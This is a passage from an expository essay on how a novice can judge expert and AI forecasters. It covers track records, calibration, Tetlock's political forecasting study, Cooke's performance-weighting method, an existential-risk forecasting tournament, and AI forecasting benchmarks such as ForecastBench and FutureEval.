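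Kahneman and Klein never fully agreed. They say their sharpest differences were emotional, since Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident pseudo-experts fail and Klein enjoyed hearing about the failures of bureaucratic procedures. When an organisation resists replacing its experts with a formula, Kahneman tends to see the resistance as an obstacle to overcome, while Klein tends to see it as a reason to doubt the formula. Their research traditions also use different standards. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition compare experts with the best available formula, while those in Klein's compare them with the best people in the profession, whom they usually identify by asking colleagues. An experienced clinician may therefore meet Klein's standard but not Kahneman's. Kahneman's standard is more useful to a novice who could consult the formula instead of the expert, but in some situations, such as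 a fire, no formula is available.

### Weather forecasters and political experts

Weather forecasting meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, at least over short periods. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) examined routine and experimental American programmes in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. It concluded that weather forecasters can do this reliably. *Calibration of Probabilities*, a 1981 review, also found experienced weather forecasters "quite well calibrated", and noted that they typically had several years of practice in assessing probabilities. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) ranks them with professional bridge players among the best-calibrated groups, and credits the habit of making explicit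 predictions and revising them after clear, timely feedback.

According to Gardner and Tetlock, weather forecasts become less accurate after three or four days, and after a week "you might as well flip a coin". That is too harsh, because anyone who knows how often it rains in June can do better than a coin, but a forecaster's record on tomorrow's weather is little evidence of how well they can predict next month's. During the Second World War, the future Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow found that the army's month-long forecasts were worthless, and his superiors told him that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts for planning.

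The largest study of political experts found far less skill. Over about two decades, Philip Tetlock questioned 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, put the total at 82,361 forecasts. Other accounts give about 28,000, probably because most questions asked for three probabilities. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of a question about whether a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%.

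The average expert did only slightly better than someone who gave each answer the same probability, and slightly worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same. The experts barely beat well-informed non-experts, and did no better in their own specialities than outside them. They did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, who performed terribly, but formal statistical models beat all the human forecasters.

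The average combines two groups of experts who scored differently. Tetlock called experts "hedgehogs" if they explained most events with one big idea, and "foxes" if they drew on many sources and doubted grand theories. *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* lists their results on a scale where higher is better. The foxes scored 0.015 and the hedgehogs −0.025, while assigning equal probabilities to every outcome scored −0.01. A cautious rule that extended recent trends scored 0.035, and the best statistical models scored 0.07. But two other simple rules, based on how often each outcome had occurred in the recent past, scored −0.025 and −0.045, no better than the hedgehogs. So only some simple rules beat the experts, and a novice has to choose a rule before seeing the results.

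Foxes also learned more from their mistakes. Tetlock calculated that when events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59% of the amount that their own earlier probabilities required, and hedgehogs by 19%. Many experts said that their failed predictions had almost come true, but hardly any said the same about a rival's. So even when experts in politics see the outcome, they may not treat it as feedback.

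The economist Bryan Caplan objects that the study was unfair to experts because it asked hard questions and offered only sensible answers, so random guessing could not produce an absurd forecast such as growth of a million per cent. He argues that experts would have looked much better on easier questions with more room for absurd answers. Collins replies that the extrapolation rules are a fairer comparison than random guessing, and the experts did worse than those too. The experts also had little reason to try hard. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that they were anonymous and had no public contest to win.

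In the forecasting tournament that the American intelligence services sponsored from 2011 to 2013, five research programmes competed on more than 200 questions about matters such as oil prices, clashes in the East China Sea and changes of leader in Zimbabwe. The superforecasters described earlier came from this tournament, and most kept their rank the following year. Some people can therefore predict political events better than others, at least over the periods that the tournament covered.

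Kahneman and Klein concluded from the earlier study that long-term political forecasting was "simply impossible", because highly educated experts consistently failed to beat newspaper readers. But statistical models did much better than the experts on Tetlock's questions, so the experts must have missed something predictable, and their failure does not show that politics in general is unpredictable. The conclusion may still hold for distant events, since the models may have gained their advantage on shorter forecasts.

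### Why fame and status are poor substitutes

Few political experts have a scored record, so audiences often rely on fame instead, which may be worse than choosing an expert at random. Reason's *Expert Predictions Often Aren't* quotes Menand's summary of Tetlock's finding that better-known experts tend to make less reliable forecasts. In *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock explains that journalists and viewers prefer "hedgehogs", experts who tell simple, dramatic stories, to "foxes", who keep saying "however". In his study, optimists gave an average probability of 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bleak ones that came true 12% of the time.

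The opinion of other experts seems a safer substitute. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested it with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. After brief introductions, the participants rated themselves and one another from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer factual questions about the workshop's subject. Each group then answered five to ten questions, discussed them and answered again.

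The participants largely agreed about who the experts were. People's ratings of themselves correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, and in every workshop people with more years of experience tended to get higher ratings. But the ratings were a poor guide to accuracy, with no statistically significant link between the two in any workshop, before or after the discussion.

Burgman and colleagues conclude that status cannot identify the most accurate people, but their data support a milder conclusion. People with higher ratings were more accurate in nine of the twelve comparisons (six workshops, two rounds each), and the average correlation, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.18. In a workshop of 20 people, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. The result also casts some doubt on Klein's practice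 of asking colleagues who the experts are, though fire officers who have worked together for years know far more about one another than these participants did.

After discussion, the average of a group's answers was generally at least as accurate as the answers its highest-rated member had given beforehand, so a novice who could consult the whole group would not have needed to pick out its best member.

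### When a mediocre record is the best available

A record close to chance may come from a bad forecaster or from a field that nobody can predict well. Suppose half of a set of events each have a 55% chance of happening, the other half each have a 45% chance, and forecasters can learn only which half an event belongs to. The best possible forecaster, who gives those probabilities, would average a Brier score of 0.2475 (lower is better), while someone who always says 50% would get 0.25. The same 0.2475 on eclipses would indicate a bad forecaster, because astronomers can predict eclipses almost perfectly.

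The earlier calculation for comparing two forecasters implies that an advantage this small would take about 1,500 independent questions to reach statistical significance, and about 3,100 to reach it four times out of five. At 50 questions a year, collecting 3,100 would take over sixty years. A novice who sees no difference between the two after a decade has therefore learned almost nothing about which of them has skill.

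A novice can learn more by comparing the expert's record with those of a simple rule and rival experts. If the rule does as well on the same questions, the record gives no reason to think the expert has special insight. If a rival does much better, the field must be more predictable than the expert's record suggested. But if every expert and every rule does badly, the novice can't tell whether the field is unpredictable or everyone has overlooked the same useful cue. Kahneman and Klein mention baseball scouts, who had plenty of chances to learn but still gave too much weight to how a player looked.

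Formulas are especially useful to compare with experts in low-validity fields because they are consistent. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgment with mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and the people in eight, with no clear difference in the other 65. In another study, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he built a formula that imitated how that person had weighed the test results. On new cases, the formula nearly always did better than the clinician, who had some real knowledge but applied it inconsistently.

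Armstrong advises anyone who must hire an expert forecaster to hire the cheapest. He argues that expertise beyond a minimal level, such as that of an introductory course, adds almost nothing to accuracy. This seems too sweeping, since some forecasters in the later tournament were consistently better than others. But his advice makes sense where even the best forecaster can have only a small advantage, because a novice who fails to find that forecaster loses little.

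The exception is someone who can use a small advantage many times. A gambler who wins 55% of even-money bets can expect to make $1,000 from a thousand bets of $10. A voter deciding which pundit to believe can't use a five-point edge this way, but could average the pundits' forecasts instead. In Tetlock's study, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, and the average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70% of individual foxes.

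### Proofs that a computer can check

Shanteau found real expertise among mathematicians, and AI has since made mathematics an extreme case of a field with good feedback. By 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and some of these proofs also had versions that a proof checker could read. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps. An AI system can test one attempt after another with the checker, so it gets far more practice with clear feedback than any person could.

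A novice who does not understand a line of the proof can also see whether the checker accepts it, without waiting for a predicted event such as an eclipse. The novice must trust that the checker works, which is easier if several independent programs agree. The formal statement must also mean the same as the claim in ordinary language. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone defined "prime" so that it included every odd number, the conjecture would be easy to prove, and the checker would correctly accept a proof of the wrong claim. A novice may need a mathematician to read the definitions, but that is usually much less work than reading the proof.

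Once a proof has passed checking, a novice can believe the theorem without a track record, even if the system found the proof by luck after failing on a thousand other problems. The novice does need a track record to predict whether the system will solve the next problem. That record must include failures, because a company that announces six proofs may have tried sixty problems or six thousand.

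Such a record is much weaker evidence about questions that no checker can settle, such as which of two mathematical theories deserves ten years of work, or which research proposal to fund. One reason is that the checker may be responsible for much of the success. Suppose that each of a system's attempts at a proof has a 1% chance of being right. If the system makes 500 independent attempts and the checker throws out the bad ones, the chance of finding a correct proof is

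1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

When a question has no checker, the novice would get one of those attempts and could not tell whether it was good. If the system were no more reliable on such questions than in mathematics, its answer would be wrong 99 times out of 100.

Proving theorems is also a different task from reasoning about economics. Kahneman and Klein note that a financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will do well but unable to judge whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, a system that has learned to prove theorems has practised on questions with definite answers from agreed axioms. Some of that ability should help in economics, where long arguments must also be consistent. But economic arguments often fail because a premise is false, and a proof checker tests only whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

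A novice could get somewhat better evidence by asking for a record of the system's predictions about its own proofs. Before each run of the checker, the system would give a probability that its proof was correct, and someone else would log that probability and the result. If the system's Brier score over several hundred proofs was better than the score for always giving its average success rate, that would show that it could tell its good arguments from its bad ones without the checker's help. That ability is closer to what the novice needs when there is no checker, but this record, too, would come entirely from mathematics.

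## From questions that get answered to questions that do not

Novices often need advice on questions that nobody will answer in time to score the adviser. People will know by 2100 whether a catastrophe has struck this century, but that is too late for someone choosing an expert today. Whether it is wrong to eat animals may never have an answer that everyone can check. A track record contains only resolved questions, so a novice who relies on one for unresolvable questions like these is assuming transfer, the step from success on one set of questions to expected success on a different set.

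1. The source did well on past questions of a certain kind.
2. The present question is of the same kind, or calls on the same ability.
3. So the source will probably do well on the present question.

A complete and well-scored record can establish the first premise. It cannot establish the second, because every question belongs to many kinds at once.

### Which past questions count

Suppose an epidemiologist has made 60 yes-or-no forecasts, and a novice wants to know whether to believe her about the risk of a pandemic in the next thirty years. The novice calculates the epidemiologist's skill score, which compares her accuracy with that of someone who always forecasts the base rate.

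| Past questions | Forecasts | Her Brier score | Base-rate score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will cases of a known disease rise next week? | 50 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Will a new virus spread abroad? | 10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| All disease questions | 60 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Statisticians call the past cases used to judge a new case its reference class. The epidemiologist looks skilled if the reference class is all disease questions, but she did worse than the base rate on new viruses. The narrower class seems more relevant, but it contains only ten forecasts, so bad luck could explain the result. None of her sixty forecasts looked thirty years ahead.

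A novice who picks the class after seeing the scores can reach either verdict, so it is better to pick it beforehand. But picking well requires some idea of what the successes depended on. If the epidemiologist did well because she had fresh data on current cases, that advantage will not help her predict the 2050s, whereas skill at weighing evidence might.

Transfer would be much easier to defend if some people were good at being right in general. Slate Star Codex's blog post *The General Factor Of Correctness* discusses whether people who get one controversial question right tend to get unrelated ones right too. Its example is the once-fringe theory, since supported by evidence, that people reached the Americas before the Clovis culture. If there is a general ability to be right, someone who knows no economics could favor the economic views of economists who believed this theory early.

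The post describes four problems with testing the idea. People who always side with the experts will have good records without any special ability, so only departures from expert opinion should count. The supposed ability may just be intelligence or education. People who believe in Bigfoot may be wrong about most things, which would produce a correlation without showing that anyone is unusually good at being right. The tests may only pick out people who are good at stating probabilities.

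In the post's data, from a survey of readers of the website Less Wrong, a rough measure of calibration correlated weakly with belief in global warming (0.13) and support for immigration (0.06). A correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in people's answers. According to the post, the superforecasters are more encouraging, but they had proved themselves only on international affairs.

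Even if the general ability exists, a few correct answers in another field are weak evidence that an expert has it. Suppose half of all economists are good judges, who are right on 60% of disputed questions in any field, and the other half are right on 50%. A novice can expect an economist picked at random to be right on 55% of disputed economic questions. Learning that she was right about one dispute in archaeology raises that expectation to 55.5%, and learning that she was right about ten out of ten raises it to 58.6%. A whole school of economists who were right about archaeology would not be much better evidence, because colleagues who share teachers and opinions can all be right through one lucky guess.

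### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed the "classical model", a method that tests experts on questions chosen to resemble the one that matters. Each expert answers the target questions, whose answers nobody knows, and a set of "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or soon will but the experts do not. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of food poisoning. American inspectors tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef in 2016, and 48 experts had to say how many contained salmonella, to which the correct answer was 200.

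For each question, experts give a low figure, a middle figure and a high figure. They should think there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the low figure, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the high one. The analyst then does the following:

1. Score each expert's statistical accuracy. The truth should fall into the four intervals that the three figures create 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The score is the probability that an expert whose figures were right in this sense would show a mismatch at least as large by luck.
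2. Score each expert's informativeness, which is higher when the ranges are narrower.
3. Multiply the two scores to get the expert's weight, but give zero weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a cutoff. Choose the cutoff that gives the weighted group the best combined score on the seeds.
4. Average the experts' probabilities on the target questions, using these weights.

For the first step, let s be the share of the N seed answers that fell into an interval and p the share that should have. The analyst calculates

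2N × sum of s ln(s/p)

over the four intervals, and a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom) turns the result into a probability. Suppose there are ten seeds, and the answers split evenly between the upper and lower halves of an expert's ranges. If two of the ten fall outside the low and high figures, statistical accuracy is 0.83. If four do, it is 0.10, and if six do, it is 0.002. Informativeness varies much less, and roughly doubles when the ranges are half as wide. An expert with six misses and ranges half as wide as those of an expert with two misses would therefore get less than 1% of the other's weight, even with no cutoff. The method punishes overconfidence severely. According to Cooke and Goossens (2008), one expert received all the weight in 15 of the first 45 studies.

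Cooke deliberately does not add up Brier scores. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes two hypothetical experts who forecast rain on 1,000 days, each using the same ten probabilities from 5% to 95% equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated. When the second gives a probability below 50%, it never rains, and when the second gives one above 50%, it always rains. The second has the better Brier score, about 0.08 against 0.17, and Cooke thinks this shows that the Brier score rewards the wrong thing. He has a point if the client will use the stated probabilities directly in a safety calculation. But a novice who can correct for poor calibration, as with forecaster D earlier, should prefer the second expert.

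### Whether the weights work on new questions

Weights fitted to the seeds need a test on new questions, just as trading rules fitted to past prices do. Researchers can seldom use the target questions for this, because their answers rarely become known. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights with 80% of the seeds in each study and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every split. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this one-sided would occur about once in a thousand tries. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better in 42.

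On the held-out questions, the weighted groups gave narrower ranges and were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their statistical accuracy was somewhat worse, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54. A client who needs a usable range may welcome that trade, though one who mainly fears surprises might not.

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked how well the method does on new questions. He removed one seed at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Weighting won in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Cooke (2008) replied in *Response to discussants*, where he split the seeds of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Other researchers who removed seeds one at a time found a significant advantage across 28 studies and then none across 40, although Colson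 and Cooke say those researchers' figures do not match the original studies.

Cooke argues that removing one seed at a time is biased against weighting, as a coin-toss example shows. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two deserve equal weight, and their average forecast is a sensible 50%. Removing one tail leaves an extra head, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the weighted forecast for tails falls to 32%. The tester then scores that forecast on the removed tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the weighted forecast gives every removed result a 32% chance instead of 50%.

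The bias exists because the weights can depend heavily on a single seed question. In a study of how pollution spreads through the air, which had 23 seeds, removing one seed could move an expert's weight from 41% to 100%. Weighting can also fail badly. In a study called San Diego, it beat equal weighting on the seeds used to set the weights, but on held-out seeds its combined score was less than half as good. Overall, the evidence favours weighting, though Cooke invented the method and co-wrote the largest recent tests of it.

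In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues report a more basic objection, that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling answers at random among the members of each panel. If the differences between experts were only luck, the shuffled panels should have looked like the real ones. They did not, and the odds against this happening by chance were at least a million to one. So some experts really were better than others at the seed questions.

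None of these tests shows that the same experts were better at the target questions. Whether performance on the seeds carries over to the targets depends on how well the analyst chose the seeds. Cooke and Goossens describe a study of Dutch dikes in which the seeds compared predicted with measured water levels about 2 metres above the baseline, and the targets were the same comparison above 3.5 metres. Those questions are similar, unless water behaves differently in extreme floods. In a study of space debris, the seeds were the numbers of tracked particles that entered orbit in past years, and the targets concerned debris in the next ten years. The experts did not know the yearly numbers, so their scores were weak evidence of how well they could predict future debris.

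In one rare case, the answers to the target questions became known a year later. Property managers and risk analysts predicted published office rents in Dutch cities as seed questions, and the rents of their own firm's buildings as targets. When Cooke used the first half of the questions to set weights, the weighted group's combined score on the second half was 0.24, against 0.03 for the equally weighted group. Yet Cooke and Goossens note that over all the questions, the equally weighted group's middle estimates were slightly closer to the truth. The case supports transfer from seeds to targets, but only from rents to other rents over one year.

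### A tournament about the end of the world

The forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament reached much further ahead. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were specialists in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, whose earlier successes were on questions that resolved within about two years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. For a lesser catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%.

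The organisers hoped that the short-term questions would show whom to believe about the long-term ones. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

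The tie is some evidence for a general forecasting ability, since the superforecasters matched specialists on the specialists' own subjects. But individual participants did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue. The Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Such questions favour people who expect little to change, and someone who always expects that will think extinction unlikely however great the danger is.

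The tie also hides opposite results in different subjects. Four questions were about AI progress, three on language models' test scores and one on when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the progress that occurred a probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. For the gold medal alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. On climate technology, both groups overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air by 2024. Specialists expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

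A novice deciding whom to believe about extinction from AI therefore faces the reference class problem again. Neither group did better across all 38 questions, but the specialists, who also gave the higher estimates of risk, did better on the four about AI. Those four outcomes all reflect how fast AI improved between 2022 and 2025, so they are closer to one outcome than to four. On a typical one, the specialists gave what happened about three times the probability that the superforecasters did. The ratio for all four together would be about 65, but only if the outcomes were independent. Forecasters who are right that AI will improve quickly can also still be wrong about the risk of extinction.

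Across all participants, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-run risks were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is evidence against a strong link, because 169 participants would probably have been enough to detect it if the most accurate people had been far more or far less worried than the rest.

A weaker link could easily have gone unnoticed. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Suppose the true correlation between forecasting skill and low estimates of risk is 0.3, but only a quarter of the variation in scores on 38 questions comes from lasting skill and the rest is luck. The expected correlation with the scores is then

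0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15,

and a study of this size would miss it about half the time. Since many of the 38 questions are related, luck may play an even larger part than this.

Accuracy so far gives no reason to prefer either group, but this does not show that the two are equally reliable about 2100. More questions of the same type might not help, because people who disagree about the distant future often agree about the near future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that participants who were very worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. If two people give the same forecasts for 2025, no event in 2025 can show which of them is right about 2100.

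A novice can at least avoid choosing between forecasters by using the median of the participants' forecasts. The median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, though this finding also comes from the 38 resolved questions.

### What researchers score instead of outcomes

One idea for scoring people when outcomes are missing is to ask them to predict one another's forecasts, which is called intersubjective scoring. In the tournament, participants who predicted others' forecasts well gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

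This measures how well people know each other's opinions. That has some value, because a person who can predict what opponents will say has probably understood them. But it can also reward people for holding typical opinions. Suppose five people put a risk at 1%, 1%, 2%, 6% and 20%, and each assumes that the others think as they do. If they are asked to predict the group's median, the person who believes 2% gets it exactly right and the person who believes 20% does worst, whatever the true risk is. Something like this may have happened in the tournament, since Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were.

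Other people's opinions are a good stand-in for the truth only if those people are mostly right. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) examined 40 panels with 698 experts, who had all answered questions with known answers and were not predicting one another. Agreement within a panel did not predict how well it performed. Experts who agreed more with their colleagues about what to expect tended to have better statistical accuracy if their panel was accurate on the whole, and worse if it was inaccurate. To use the score, a novice would therefore need to know which type of panel it came from, and a novice who could tell that would have little need for the score.

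> The choice of peers matters as well.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts to estimate when computers capable of subjective experience would exist and to forecast their peers' answers. The median expert put the chance at 50% by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find such minds likely or important. Someone who predicted these answers perfectly would have shown knowledge of this group, and another group might have answered differently.

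Another approach is to score people on milestones that come sooner. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes tournaments that keep strict scoring of short-term forecasts while trying new methods for long-term disputes. The 2022 tournament already has questions that resolve in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and specialists 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

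Milestones measure whether someone foresaw the steps, but not whether they know where the steps lead. If M is a milestone and C is a catastrophe, then

P(C) = P(C | M) × P(M) + P(C | not M) × P(not M).

The milestone question tests only P(M). Suppose Ann and Ben both give a powerful AI system a 20% chance of arriving by 2030. Ann thinks the chance of catastrophe if it arrives is 30%, and Ben thinks it is 1%. In 2030 they will have identical scores and will still disagree by a factor of thirty about that risk. A milestone is more useful if the two sides disagree about how likely it is but agree beforehand on what it would mean. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that the field still lacks resolved forecasts with which to check calibration. They recommend naming in advance the observable events that should make planners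 reconsider. That helps planners even if it does not identify the best forecaster.

Researchers can also judge the written explanations that come with forecasts. The tournament paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted others' forecasts well, and the organisers are testing whether both are early signs of long-range reliability. Persuasiveness measures an explanation's effect on readers, so a convincing writer may still be wrong, and readers who already disagree may be impossible to convince. After four months of discussion, neither specialists nor superforecasters had changed the other group's views much.

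Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because the risk of being embarrassed by an outcome was remote. The format may also be to blame, since one participant recalled spending about ninety minutes on a single forecast and usually waiting more than a week for comments, by which time the details had faded. Independent judges could instead rate explanations for sound use of evidence rather than persuasiveness. These ratings would measure how careful the reasoning appears, but a forecaster can reason carefully from a false assumption.

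Researchers can check whether any of these substitutes is associated with accuracy, but only on questions whose answers are known. If good explanations accompanied accurate forecasts about 2025, a novice would still have to assume that the same holds for forecasts about 2100. The substitutes therefore add evidence, but relying on them still requires assuming that patterns found in answered questions extend to unanswered ones.

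Large errors can also go unnoticed when there are no outcomes to check estimates against. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the question asked for odds instead of percentages. If the question had been about tomorrow's rain, a researcher could soon have found out which wording produced better answers.

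### Moral and philosophical questions

Goldman's solution for novices was that time can let everyone check some expert claims, as when the day of a predicted eclipse arrives. Most moral and philosophical claims never become checkable in this way. If one philosopher says that eating animals is wrong and another denies it, no later event will show novices who was right. Some philosophers doubt that there is any fact to be right about. Either way, a novice cannot accept even the first premise of the transfer argument, because there are no scored moral successes to transfer from.

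When people today agree with a past thinker's moral view, their agreement is another opinion, not an outcome that can test the view. Around 1785, Jeremy Bentham argued in an unpublished essay that the law should not punish sex between men, and British law no longer punishes it. If he reached his view by a reliable method, perhaps the same method deserves trust on questions that still divide people. But a reader who thinks that morals have declined since 1785 would mark his answer wrong. The essay was also picked because it looks like a success, and a fair list would include Bentham's other proposals, such as the Panopticon, a prison whose inmates could never tell whether a guard was watching them.

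A better reply is that moral questions usually contain parts that a novice can check. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. How long each patient would live with the kidney is a factual question, and a doctor can have a scored record of such predictions. Whether the hospital's reasons are consistent is a question of logic. A philosopher might point out that maximising years of life would almost always put older patients last, which the hospital may not accept. A novice can often follow such an argument once someone has set it out, and so need not take it on trust.

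Moral philosophers have some real expertise. They can be better than most people at finding hidden assumptions and contradictions, and a novice can sometimes confirm that they have found one. But this expertise is limited, because a person can reason consistently from a terrible principle.

The doctor's survival forecasts may be excellent, and the novice should use them. But nobody has a track record on whether extra years for one patient matter more than the other patient's longer wait. Since that question remains, the forecasts give the novice no further reason to accept the doctor's view of who should get the kidney.

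## What AI forecasters' records cover

An AI forecaster is a language model combined with search tools, prompts and aggregation to produce probabilities. It can answer hundreds of questions in a day, so within months it can build a longer scored record than most human experts ever have. In 2026 the best of these systems roughly matched the best human forecasters in two public tests. But the scored questions were mostly about what would happen in the next few weeks or months. A novice may want to know other things, such as what a new tax would do or how large an epidemic could get.

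### How the tests work

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which has 500 yes-or-no questions in each round. A program generates half of them, the "dataset questions", from records such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half, the "market questions", come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. With each market question, forecasters see the crowd's probability, taken from the market's price ten days before their forecasts are due.

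The Forecasting Research Institute cannot score a system's forecasts until the questions have answers. According to its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), a new system joins a preliminary leaderboard once at least 225 dataset questions have answers, usually after about ten days. It joins the main leaderboard, which also counts market questions, after 50 days.

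Metaculus runs a separate series of tournaments called FutureEval, in which AI forecasters ("bots") and human professionals answer the same questions. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the early 2026 tournament, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Some questions asked for a number, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus chose partly for their past accuracy, answered 99 of the questions. They had three days for each question, while the bots had the last hour and a half of that time and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

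Metaculus then compared a team of the professionals with a team of the ten best bots. It picked those bots by their scores on questions the professionals had not answered, so luck in the selection could not inflate the bots' result.

### Why tests on past questions can mislead

A backtest asks an AI forecaster questions whose answers are already known. It takes hours instead of months, but information from after the event can leak in. The model's training data may include the outcome, or a search may turn up a later article that the search engine has misdated. Telling the model to ignore the outcome does not solve the problem. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus analyses and about 80 outside sources, cites a 52% gap in Brier scores between models told to ignore the outcome and models that had no information about it.

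When two forecasters' scores are close, a few leaked answers can determine which one looks better. The review describes AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.108 in a backtest on ForecastBench questions, slightly better than the median superforecaster's 0.111. Leaked answers to 3% of the questions could account for that difference. The system's developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results, but a forecaster may read many results for each question, so the share of affected questions could be higher. They also ran a live test, but its 64 questions were too few to show whether the system or the market was more accurate.

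In another backtest, on 177 questions, a language model scored 0.0934 and a human crowd scored 0.0952. The model's developers had corrected its probabilities for poor calibration but had not done the same for the crowd. Without the correction, the model's score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's. The review concluded in spring 2026 that such results did not show that any bot equalled a superforecaster. Live tests have since provided better evidence.

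### How close the best systems are to the best people

In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues reported that superforecasters still outperformed AI models on ForecastBench. The best model in their sample, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute had found several systems "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

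"Indistinguishable" here means the institute could not rule out equal accuracy. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. None of these values is low enough to show a difference, but a small real difference could easily have produced them.

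The FutureEval results support the same conclusion. The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
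|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots would score −20 if they gave 57% to an outcome to which the professionals gave 70%, and −0.26 if they gave it 69.8%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the −0.26 gap, which implies a margin of error of about six score points in either direction. Either group could therefore still have a real advantage, such as the professionals saying 70% when the bots say 66%.

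Individual bots did worse than the bot team. In the summer tournament, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that partway through another Metaculus contest, the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places. He works with Preseen, which makes one of the leading bots, but he compares these results to exhibition matches and doesn't treat them as proof of equality.

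### The dispute over the human baseline

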